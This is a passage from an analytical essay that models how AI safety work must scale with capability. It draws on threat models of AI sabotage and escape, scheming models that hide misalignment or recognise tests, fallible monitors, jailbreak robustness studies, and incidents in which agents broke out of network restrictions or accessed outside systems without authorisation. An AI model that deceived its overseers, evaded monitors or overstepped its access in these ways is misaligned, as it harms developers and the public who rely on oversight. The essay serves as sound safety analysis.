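Even some of the six may implicitly assume a growing requirement. The probabilities of catastrophe that Hazem and Jones use are judgements about future systems, and a forecaster who expects alignment to get harder would already have given a higher number. But the models can't show how their results should change if AI becomes more capable than the forecaster expected. That requires a model that includes capability as a variable, like those of Aschenbrenner and Gan.

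| Model | What extra work does | Main result | Requirement curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdoom model | Cuts risk logarithmically, up to 100,000 people | 49 microdooms per career, or 10 if linear | Fixed |
| Taylor's career estimate, corrected | Adds less as the field grows | The next researcher adds less than the average | Fixed |
| Hazem | Cuts risk by 5% per doubling | A career equals donating $5.1 million a year | Fixed, with a heavy tail |
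| Dickens | Brings spending closer to the cost of a solution | 12% chance of solving alignment | Fixed, at $1 billion to $1 trillion |
| Froolow's race model | Not modelled | 6.7% risk of catastrophe, not 9.8% | Fixed in calendar time; stepped in one variant |
| Jones | Cuts avoidable risk exponentially | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year | Fixed, with a 50% chance that nothing is enough |
| Center for AI Safety's models | Adds research-years | 4.7 to 29,000 research-years per $1 million | None |
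| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Changes yearly risk by a chosen proportion | Sign can vary between runs | None |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Adds value that declines with funding | Sign depends on attitude to risk | None |

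## Are there good reasons to expect the requirement to outgrow capability?

In cost-effectiveness models, the amount of safety work required does not depend on AI capability, so the case that the requirement grows faster than capability rests mostly on informal arguments. Many of these start from the observation that stronger AI is more dangerous, but that alone does not show that safety work has to grow.

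The risk rises if stronger systems are more dangerous without special precautions. The requirement rises only if keeping them as safe as weaker ones takes more work, and q exceeds one only if that work grows by a larger factor than capability does. The distinction matters for budgets because, in the variants of Jones's model, greater danger raised the best level of spending, while a higher cost of removing the danger could reduce that level to zero.

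### Greater stakes

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists three mechanisms. More capable systems can do more reasoning that people can't read, which makes them more likely to work against their developers without anyone noticing. Companies will also give these systems more autonomy and check less of their work, because doing so is productive. More capable systems are also better at sabotaging safety research, escaping control and then competing with humans for power.

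Greenblatt also guesses how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. He puts the risk from an AI that triples the speed of AI research at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His estimate rises to 5% for an AI that speeds research up tenfold and 25% for one just able to automate it fully. He calls these numbers very uncertain.

They describe risk without focused countermeasures, so the requirement could still be fixed, because one general method might remove the danger at all three levels. The requirement rises only if we also assume that safety work makes failures gradually rarer and that failures have to become rarer as each one does more harm.

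Suppose that each tenfold rise in capability cuts the tolerable failure rate tenfold, and that each tenfold cut in failures doubles the safety work. A tenfold rise in capability then doubles the requirement:

10^q = 2, so q = log10(2) ≈ 0.3

After a thousandfold rise in capability, the field needs eight times as much safety work, but the required safety tax falls to 1/125 of what it was.

More generally, suppose the tolerable failure rate falls as C^(−m), and each tenfold cut in failures multiplies the work by k. Then

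q = m × log10(k)

If the tolerable failure rate falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in capability (m = 1), the work required outgrows capability (q > 1) only if each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes more than ten times as much work. If a tenfold cut only doubles the work, the requirement outgrows capability only if the tolerable failure rate falls more than 2,000-fold for each tenfold rise in capability.

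Greenblatt's guesses imply that m is roughly 2.5, if capability is measured by how much the AI speeds up research. An AI that speeds up research tenfold provides 3.3 times the speed-up of one that triples it, but poses 20 times the risk, so keeping the risk at 0.25% would take a 20-fold cut.

| Work needed for each tenfold cut in failures | q if m = 1 | q if m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0.3 | 0.75 |
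| 3 times as much | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 2.5 |

Even with risk rising this steeply, the answer depends on k, which varies a great deal between kinds of safety work. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000, so k is ten for testing. Independent layers of protection require much less work. If each layer stops 90% of the failures that reach it, each tenfold cut in failures takes one more layer, so the work grows more slowly than any power of capability. But a system that can fool one monitor may well fool the next, in which case the layers are not independent.

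The value of k matters even for present systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the standards that apply to nuclear reactors. A millionfold cut in risk is six tenfold cuts, so it would take 64 times as much work if k is two and a million times as much if k is ten. The article also quotes Greenblatt, who wrote that risk seems very elastic to how hard people try, which suggests a low k.

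Hazem's rule that each doubling of safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk supports the opposite conclusion. Under that rule, cutting risk tenfold takes about 45 doublings, so q would be 13.5 even with m = 1. But the rule is a guess about the whole field's chance of averting disaster, and engineers refining a method that already works may reduce risk far more with each doubling.

### Outputs that people can't judge

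Safety work can also become less productive as AI improves, which would raise the requirement even if failures did no more harm than before.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger traces much of the difficulty to the loss of reliable feedback. When people can read a record of what a system did and tell whether it misbehaved, they can correct the problem and try again. If the system is smarter than its overseers, its problems may be too subtle for them to catch. In late 2025, Hubinger thought AI developers had not yet reached this point. AI assistance was useful for reviewing long records, but people could still understand what the models were doing by reading the records themselves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

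Hubinger adds that training may favour different behaviour in stronger models. Training selects against imitating a scheming superintelligence when a model is too weak to do it well. A strong model can imitate one well, and would hide its misalignment much better than the models that openly attempted blackmail in tests.

q exceeds one only if developers keep relying on people to judge outputs and the work of judging them grows faster than capability. Neither Hubinger nor Leike estimates how much work this takes. If judging outputs becomes impossible at some level of capability, more of the same review won't help, and the requirement jumps at that level instead of rising steeply. Developers might also switch to inspecting the model's internals, and Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why that has to get harder. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't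 clear that it can do so without thinking about the test.

### More situations to check

As companies use AI more widely, there are more actions to check and more AI systems that affect one another. Ten AI agents form 45 pairs, while 100 agents form 4,950, or 110 times as many. If the number of agents rises in proportion to capability and each pair needs its own check, q is about two.

The premise that each pair needs its own check is weak, because a single rule about what any agent may ask of another covers all the pairs at once. Checks can also be selective. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that competitors who skip them will win, assumes a company applies the measures to every action. If a company spends 50 times the normal cost on the riskiest 1% of tasks and treats the rest as usual, its total costs rise by 49%,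 compared with 4,900% if it spends that much on every task.

But checking only the risky tasks lowers the amount of work required without necessarily changing how it grows. If the risky share stays at 1%, the amount of checking still rises in proportion to the number of tasks. Greenblatt's second mechanism suggests the share will increase, since companies will trust stronger systems with more consequential work. If the number of tasks grows tenfold and the risky share rises from 1% to 10%, the number of risky tasks grows a hundredfold. If capability also grows tenfold, q for this part of the work is two.

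### Methods that stop scaling

A method that works on today's models may be useless on later ones. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, is a current example. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work to research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

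One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent.

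This is better evidence for a rising requirement than a list of dangers, because it concerns a safety method that developers already use. The change of priorities itself is weaker evidence, because the team also moved to meet immediate needs, such as investigating why Claude had misbehaved in cybersecurity incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the critical path to safe AI.

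A failing method pushes q above one only if the work its successive replacements require grows by a larger factor than capability does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement already in use. It involves training one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Both added models start as copies of the one under study, so with the same amount of training, the computation needed rises roughly in proportion to the model's size. If that pattern held, the computation this method requires would grow no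 faster than model size.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks in full. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), trained image-recognition networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Larger networks had more specialised neurons. Where a small network had one neuron for cars, for example, a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. In a preliminary audit of a language model with 32 billion parameters, 2% to 4% of the cases examined remained unexplained, and models with up to trillions of parameters looked similar. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a larger network has more neurons to examine, and knowing what each one responds to may not reveal whether the model is deceptive.

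### General solutions and better-behaved models

Error-correcting codes and fire-resistant materials show that a safety problem can have a general solution, but not that alignment has one. Unlike computer security, neither has to work against an opponent that adapts.

AI developers have had some success in reusing safety work. OpenAI's alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3, but a few years later the company could produce a fairly good aligned model in three months by reusing data and code. If staffing was similar, the new work needed fell by about two thirds while capability rose. An OpenAI researcher who described this warned against extrapolating from it, because the same techniques would stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

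Stronger models may also be easier to align because they better understand what people want. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites a 2022 Anthropic study in which alignment training improved the performance of large models but reduced that of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. But the "tax" in that study is lost performance, and a model can perform better after alignment training while still needing more safety research than its predecessor.

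The case for easy alignment had grown by early 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that models learn human values fairly well from their training text. He also expects developers to have many chances to learn from failure, since progress has been smooth. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Although this is an estimate of risk, it also implies that the requirement probably won't rise much beyond what the field has already done.

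*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) answers the objection that models are merely too weak to misbehave. It argues that they were also too weak to scheme without revealing it in their written reasoning, where nobody had seen them planning to take over the world. This argument is somewhat weaker now because models have become better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. A clean written record is therefore less reliable evidence of what a model is thinking than it was in 2025.

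### A tax that peaks and then falls

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the required safety tax to be low for early artificial general intelligence, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, and lower again for strong superintelligence. On his view, no single exponent describes the whole path.

He thinks systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base or a rival laboratory in secret. They might try to steer a leading laboratory from within, but its staff could watch for that and would hold the physical power. A large risk may take little work to remove, so this view is consistent with Greenblatt's 25% for an AI that can just automate AI research.

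Cotton-Barratt thinks it must be possible to build a mind that is designed to think usefully and safely and needs little supervision. He expects that moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out most of the general theory by the time strong superintelligence arrives, so researchers would only have to apply it to each new system. He allows that a new approach to building AI could make those methods obsolete, and says he is not very confident in the overall picture.

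His account supports a steep requirement for the next stage of AI, although a falling tax is usually an argument against one. The required tax rises when q is above one and falls when q is below one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax rises from 1% to 30% while capability investment grows a hundredfold, then falls to 3% over the next hundredfold. The safety work required grows 3,000-fold in the first stage, so q is about 1.7, but only tenfold in the second, so q is 0.5. Someone planning for the next few years should use the first figure. Using the second because the tax will eventually fall would lead to far too little work before the peak.

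Estimates of the tax vary widely. In an informal comparison from about 2023, one observer defined it as the time humanity would need to build artificial general intelligence if it waited until it was over 95% confident of safety, divided by the time it would take otherwise. In the observer's reading, machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem put the ratio at about 1, laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind put it at 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at institutions such as MIRI put it at 2 or more. The groups did not publish these figures themselves.

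If the extra time stands for safety work and the rest for capability work, those ratios correspond to safety taxes of roughly zero, 10% to 50%, and 100% or more. Each tax applies to a single capability level, so calculating q requires a second estimate at another level. If today's systems needed a 5% tax and capability investment grew a hundredfold before artificial general intelligence arrived, a 10% tax at that point would imply an average q of 1.15, and a 100% tax would imply 1.65.

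### Safety work done by AI

Advanced AI may do most safety research itself, which would increase the effort available, S, but would not by itself reduce the effort required, R(C). If a system needs 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, AI researchers that cost a tenth as much would cut the bill by 90%, but the system would still need the same amount of work. An optimist who expects AI to supply plenty of safety work can therefore agree with a pessimist that q is above one.

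The two are easy to confuse when the requirement is measured in dollars, as a safety tax often is. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times cheaper but safety research only twice as cheap. The required safety spending then rises fivefold relative to capability spending, although the amount of research needed at each capability level hasn't changed. Cotton-Barratt considers such a gap most likely around mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI may have automated some fields far more than others. Capability research may be automated first because its results are easier to measure, and because good safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research does not. He expects stronger systems to close the gap.

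Hubinger supports automating alignment research but points out that developers must first align the AI that does it, which may require solving some of the hard problems. People will probably still be doing some of the research when those problems arise, and if developers are racing, the automated researchers might not have time to finish.

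## What does the balance between attack and defence suggest?

Cotton-Barratt gives computer security as an example of an ongoing safety problem, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) gives some reason to think defenders could still get ahead. The paper examines how an attacker's prospects change when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and software flaws, growing investment favours attack at first and defence later. If AI capability corresponds to attack and safety work to defence, the requirement curve would be steep at first and then flatten.

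### Gaps in the line

Garfinkel and Dafoe let the amount an attacker must spend per dollar of defence depend on how much the defender spends in total. An attacker can go through any gap in a border wall, for example, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice a wall along half of it. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if it takes a $3 million attack to beat a $1 million defence, it takes a $6 million attack to beat a $2 million one.

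In their invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike and spreads troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Each point has room for a limited number of troops, and the attacker must outnumber the defender there to break through. Suppose the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, where it faces 0.1 units, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has three units, 1.2 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

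Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Fully covering a point must stop an attack there, and the defender must eventually be able to cover every point. Until then, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, keeping the expected number of hits to one takes 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100 and 3,000 against 1,000. The number of interceptors needed grows faster than the number of missiles, with q a little above one. Defensive drones might do better than interceptors because they can hover, coordinate and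 deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough swarms would favour the defender.

### A finite stock of flaws

Their software model concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. The defender's systems contain N flaws and nobody adds new ones. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. With C for the attacker's effort and S for the defender's, both no greater than N,

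expected zero days = C × (1 − S/N)

The attacker finds C flaws, but the defender has already found a fraction S/N of them. With 100 flaws in total, the attacker can expect 9 zero days if both sides spend 10 units, 25 if both spend 50, 9 if both spend 90 and none if both spend 100.

Suppose the defender can tolerate T zero days. Rearranging the formula gives a requirement curve:

R(C) = N × (1 − T/C)

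This holds for C between T and N. Above N, the attacker has no more flaws to find, and the requirement stays at N − T. With 100 flaws and a tolerance of one, the requirement grows faster than proportionally only while the attacker's effort is below 2 units. The requirement is 50 units when the attacker's effort is 2, 90 when it is 10, and never more than 99. The required ratio of defence to attack peaks at 25 and falls to about 0.1 when the attacker's effort reaches 1,000 units, much like the safety tax that Cotton-Barratt expects to peak and then decline.

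The result changes if greater capability also creates flaws, for example because companies connect AI to more systems. The table uses invented numbers. All three stocks contain 100 flaws when the attacker spends 10 units, and the defender tolerates one zero day.

| Attacker's effort (C) | Defence needed, 100 flaws | Defence needed, 10 × C flaws | Defence needed, C² flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
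| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 99 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 9,990 | 999,000 |

At high capability, q equals the exponent with which the number of flaws grows, which is zero, one or two in these cases. The theory therefore supports q below one only if the number of flaws grows more slowly than capability.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach a similar division for attacks on AI systems. They assume that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given unresolved attack, that repairs work and that they last. The defender then covers all N possible attacks with probability 1 − δ after

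ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. If ε is 10% and δ is 5%, 100 attacks take 77 rounds and 10,000 take only 123. But that comparison holds ε constant, and a fixed amount of testing spread over a hundred times as many attacks would probably find each one less often. If the set of attacks keeps growing, as when a model accepts longer inputs, the defender can eventually cover every particular attack and still have some attack uncovered at every moment.

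There is evidence that the number of targets open to attackers is growing. VulnCheck, a security company, found that attackers in the first half of 2026 were exploiting AI products, including agents and model-building tools. Defenders are also trying to reverse this growth by removing what attackers can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the researcher Halvar Flake's view that this is "the one thing that reliably works".

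### Finding and fixing in 2026

In 2026, attackers and defenders both became much better at finding software flaws. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted slightly fewer, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, but Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* points out that part of it comes from databases adding old records and widening their coverage.

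The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If the number of flaws doubles and that share stays constant, the number exploited also doubles, but other counts show a smaller increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. The Next Web reports roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The danger seems to have risen much less than the number of discoveries.

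These figures don't show where the world is on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Defenders know about published flaws, but nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered or are known only to attackers. One would expect record numbers of discoveries whether defenders were using up a finite stock of flaws or the stock was growing.

The data do show that finding a flaw is very different from fixing it, although the model treats them as the same thing. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives industry and open-source partners its Mythos AI model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source maintainers and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of that ledger, which counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported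 to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The changes in these counts over two months, given in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), lean even more heavily towards unfixed flaws.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The ledger undercounts fixes. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it omits repairs partners make to their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. The 18,000 fixes in the title were to Anthropic's own systems, where the company can repair the flaws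 it finds. Counts of flaws can also be too high. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner whose results nobody at the company reviews first.

Even so, the gap is too large for record-keeping to explain entirely. In the 100-flaw example, suppose the attacker finds 50 flaws while the defender finds 90 but fixes only 20. The attacker can still use 40 flaws, instead of the 5 left if the defender had fixed all 90. The model should therefore measure safety effort by the number of flaws repaired, which easier searching increases only until repair capacity runs out.

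Two models explicitly include repair capacity. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) gives each organisation a pool of flaws that refills and a limited repair queue, and concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough to defend an organisation. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

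Defenders also have to fix flaws faster than before, because AI models increasingly find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected such overlap to favour defence. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, a defender facing 10 units of attack would need only 9 units of effort instead of 90. But overlap also means that an attacker will soon find any flaw the defender has found but not yet fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the rise in such rediscovery as a reason to cut the usual 90 days before a flaw is published to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Even after a patch is released, users remain exposed until they install it. Google's researchers attribute the increase in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws, rather than to a flood of new zero days.

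### Who gets to use the defence

Some later writers accept the model but question who benefits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies it to organisations that are slow to adopt new security tools, and stresses that high investment favours defence only if defenders actually invest. An attacker with AI gains an advantage over a hospital or small company that has not changed its defences, even if the best-defended companies are safer than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves open which side benefits overall, because that depends partly on who has access to models, what research gets funded and what standards apply to deployment.

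Other capabilities may favour attack at every level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts protein structures. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, full coverage of a point would then fail to stop an attack there, so more defence might never reduce the risk. As AI becomes more capable, the safety work required could level off for software security but keep rising for biology.

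### How far the analogy reaches for misalignment

An ordinary misaligned system has no outside attacker searching for its weaknesses. If it fails by accident, the risk depends on how often normal use triggers a flaw, so rare flaws may do no harm for years. At a given level of use, this makes the problem easier than security, but wider use triggers more flaws.

If an AI system works against its own developers, the attacker's effort grows with the system's capability, so it rises with every new model whether or not anyone funds the defence. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a case close to this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions, and compromised servers at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked their own developer, though they were looking for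 solutions to a benchmark and not trying to seize power.

Such a system can also undermine the assumption that testing eventually finds every flaw, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. If that lowers the chance of finding a given flaw from 10% to 0.1% per round, Majumdar and Chavan's bound for 100 attacks rises from 77 rounds to 7,601. If the chance is zero, no amount of testing will find the flaw. Repairs may also not last, because later training can weaken earlier safety training.

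Unlike network defenders, developers can change what the attacker wants. If training gives a system no reason to look for gaps, the number of gaps matters much less. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model takes the attacker's effort as given, so it applies better to containing a system that may be misaligned than to aligning it. Even containment may differ from the software case. Monitors that check every action and miss some bad ones resemble missile interceptors, and the missile example implies that the requirement grows slightly faster than the number of actions.

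The possibility of a final failure lowers the tolerance, T. Suppose the defender searches at random among 100 flaws and sometimes finds the same one again, so every 100 units of effort leave 37% of the remaining flaws undiscovered. Against an attacker who knows all 100, reducing the expected number of zero days to 1 takes about 460 units, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 920. The stricter standard doubles the work but leaves q at zero, because the number of flaws is still finite.

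A permanent failure also removes the chance to learn from attacks. Majumdar and Chavan model defenders who can invest in discovery before a compromise or in faster repair after one. They find that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Faster repair helps a company that can restore its servers, but if the first compromise is permanent, only work done beforehand can help.

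## What do measurements on AI systems show?

No study seems to have measured the growth exponent, q, directly. An ideal experiment would take several AI systems of different capability and choose one failure rate, such as harmful behaviour in 1% of a fixed set of tests. Researchers would then record how much safety work it took to bring each system down to that rate. For any two of the systems,

q = log(S2 / S1) / log(C2 / C1)

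If a system four times as capable needed eight times as much safety work, q would be log 8 / log 4, or 1.5.

To estimate q accurately, researchers would need systems that differ a lot in capability. Suppose they can measure the safety work for each system only to within a factor of two. If one system is ten times as capable as the other, the estimate of q could be wrong by as much as 0.6, and researchers could mistake a proportional requirement for a faster-growing one. If it is a thousand times as capable, the error would be at most 0.2.

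Existing studies measure only part of how the safety work required depends on AI capability. Many keep safety work constant and track how failures change with capability. Others describe a better safeguard but don't report how much work it took to develop.

### Attacks on larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) is the study closest to the ideal. It covers two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). In most of the tests, the models acted as classifiers, for example deciding whether an email was spam, while automated attacks tried to make them answer wrongly.

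Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably safer. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a model more than 50 times as large.

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the resulting examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more compute in total.

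The compute for one round rises roughly in proportion to a model's size. If larger models need fewer rounds, total compute probably grows more slowly than size, which would put q between zero and one when size is the measure of capability. This range is rough because the attacks used in training strengthened over fewer rounds for larger models, which raised the compute needed for each round.

The answer changes if capability means the attacker's compute. Howe and colleagues held the attack's success rate at 2% and compared the compute that each side needed. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. A defender therefore has to increase compute by a larger factor than the attacker does to keep up, so q is greater than one. For example, if doubling the defender's compute raised the compute the attacker needed by only 41%, the defender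 would need four times the compute to match an attacker who doubled theirs, and q would be two.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. Larger models also transferred more of their training to new situations. They kept most of their robustness when the attack changed slightly, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust to a bigger change. In the step model's terms, the transfer fraction may rise with capability, but only for threats similar to those already seen.

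All of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and companies combine several defences, whereas Howe and colleagues tested one. A newer study, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger models took more compute, partly because each attempt involves running a larger model, but their resistance didn't improve to the same extent.

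### Robustness of leading systems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares their scores on a set of difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into them.

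That conclusion supports funding safety work, but the weak correlation doesn't show that the requirement is fixed. Companies may have put more effort into protecting their more capable models. If the requirement and their effort had risen together, robustness would look unrelated to capability. We can estimate q from a plot of robustness against capability only if we also know how much safety work went into each system.

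The same problem affects UK AISI's best-known figure. Its experts tested two systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that make a model answer a wide range of prohibited requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, although UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

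But the 40-fold increase is in the attacker's effort, and it doesn't show how much work went into the safeguards. The second company's extra work was very productive if it spent twice as much on safeguards as the first, but returns were poor if it spent 100 times as much. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended areas. UK AISI saw much less progress in other areas and in models whose weights anyone can download.

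UK AISI suggests one reason the required safety work might increase with capability. A more capable system can be easier to misuse if its defences stay the same, because it may understand exchanges that a weaker monitoring model can't follow, so the monitor has to improve along with the system it protects.

### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic has published measurements for successive versions of a safeguard that uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar system with three later designs. In its tests, paid participants tried to get harmful answers to eight questions, and an attack that worked on more than five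 questions counted as a serious vulnerability.

| System | Running cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a more accurate one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
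| A check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The running cost fell by about 97% from the first design to the last. If the first design cost as much to run as the 2025 version, the last would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence that protection improved is weaker. If the last system were no more secure than the first, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. However, nobody in roughly 1,700 hours of testing found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

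The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the last protected the more capable Sonnet 4.5, so for this problem the running cost fell while capability rose. This doesn't mean q is negative, because safety effort, S, also includes the research behind each design, which the running cost leaves out. The danger also stayed much the same, since all four systems had to recognise questions about the same kinds of weapons.

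Safeguards can also block more harmless work as models become more capable, a burden on users that measures of compute don't capture. In September 2026, Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Three weeks later, it did the same for Claude Opus 5.5, but described that margin as temporary while it worked to reduce false alarms.

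### Keeping expensive measures for risky tasks

The last classifier in the table needs little extra compute, partly because its first check uses calculations the model has already done. That check covers all traffic but sends only about 5.5% of it to the classifier that needs more compute. The proposal to reserve expensive, specialised agents for the riskiest tasks applies the same principle to AI's work. The extra spending could pay for closer monitoring of agents as they work, or for models that are built to be transparent and robust and are tested more thoroughly. One way to find the risky tasks is to rank them by consequence, so that training a new frontier model or moving a major company's database comes before a small local job. Another is to redesign the work so that dangerous steps go through a few agents. Companies already do this when they give a few trusted employees access to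 the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. Governments could require approved agents for certain decisions in AI development. The expensive agents' judgements might also help to train cheaper ones.

Nobody has shown that companies can sort agents' tasks by risk reliably enough for this to work. If the riskiest 0.1% of tasks account for 95% of the danger and the sorting method misses a tenth of them, even perfect agents on the tasks it identifies could remove only about 86% of the danger.

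Anthropic's review of its own tests shows that examining only selected transcripts can save work but also miss incidents. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then ran a less intensive screen on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million, or 2%, that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as the first four, though this screen could also have left out relevant transcripts.

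### Overseeing a stronger model

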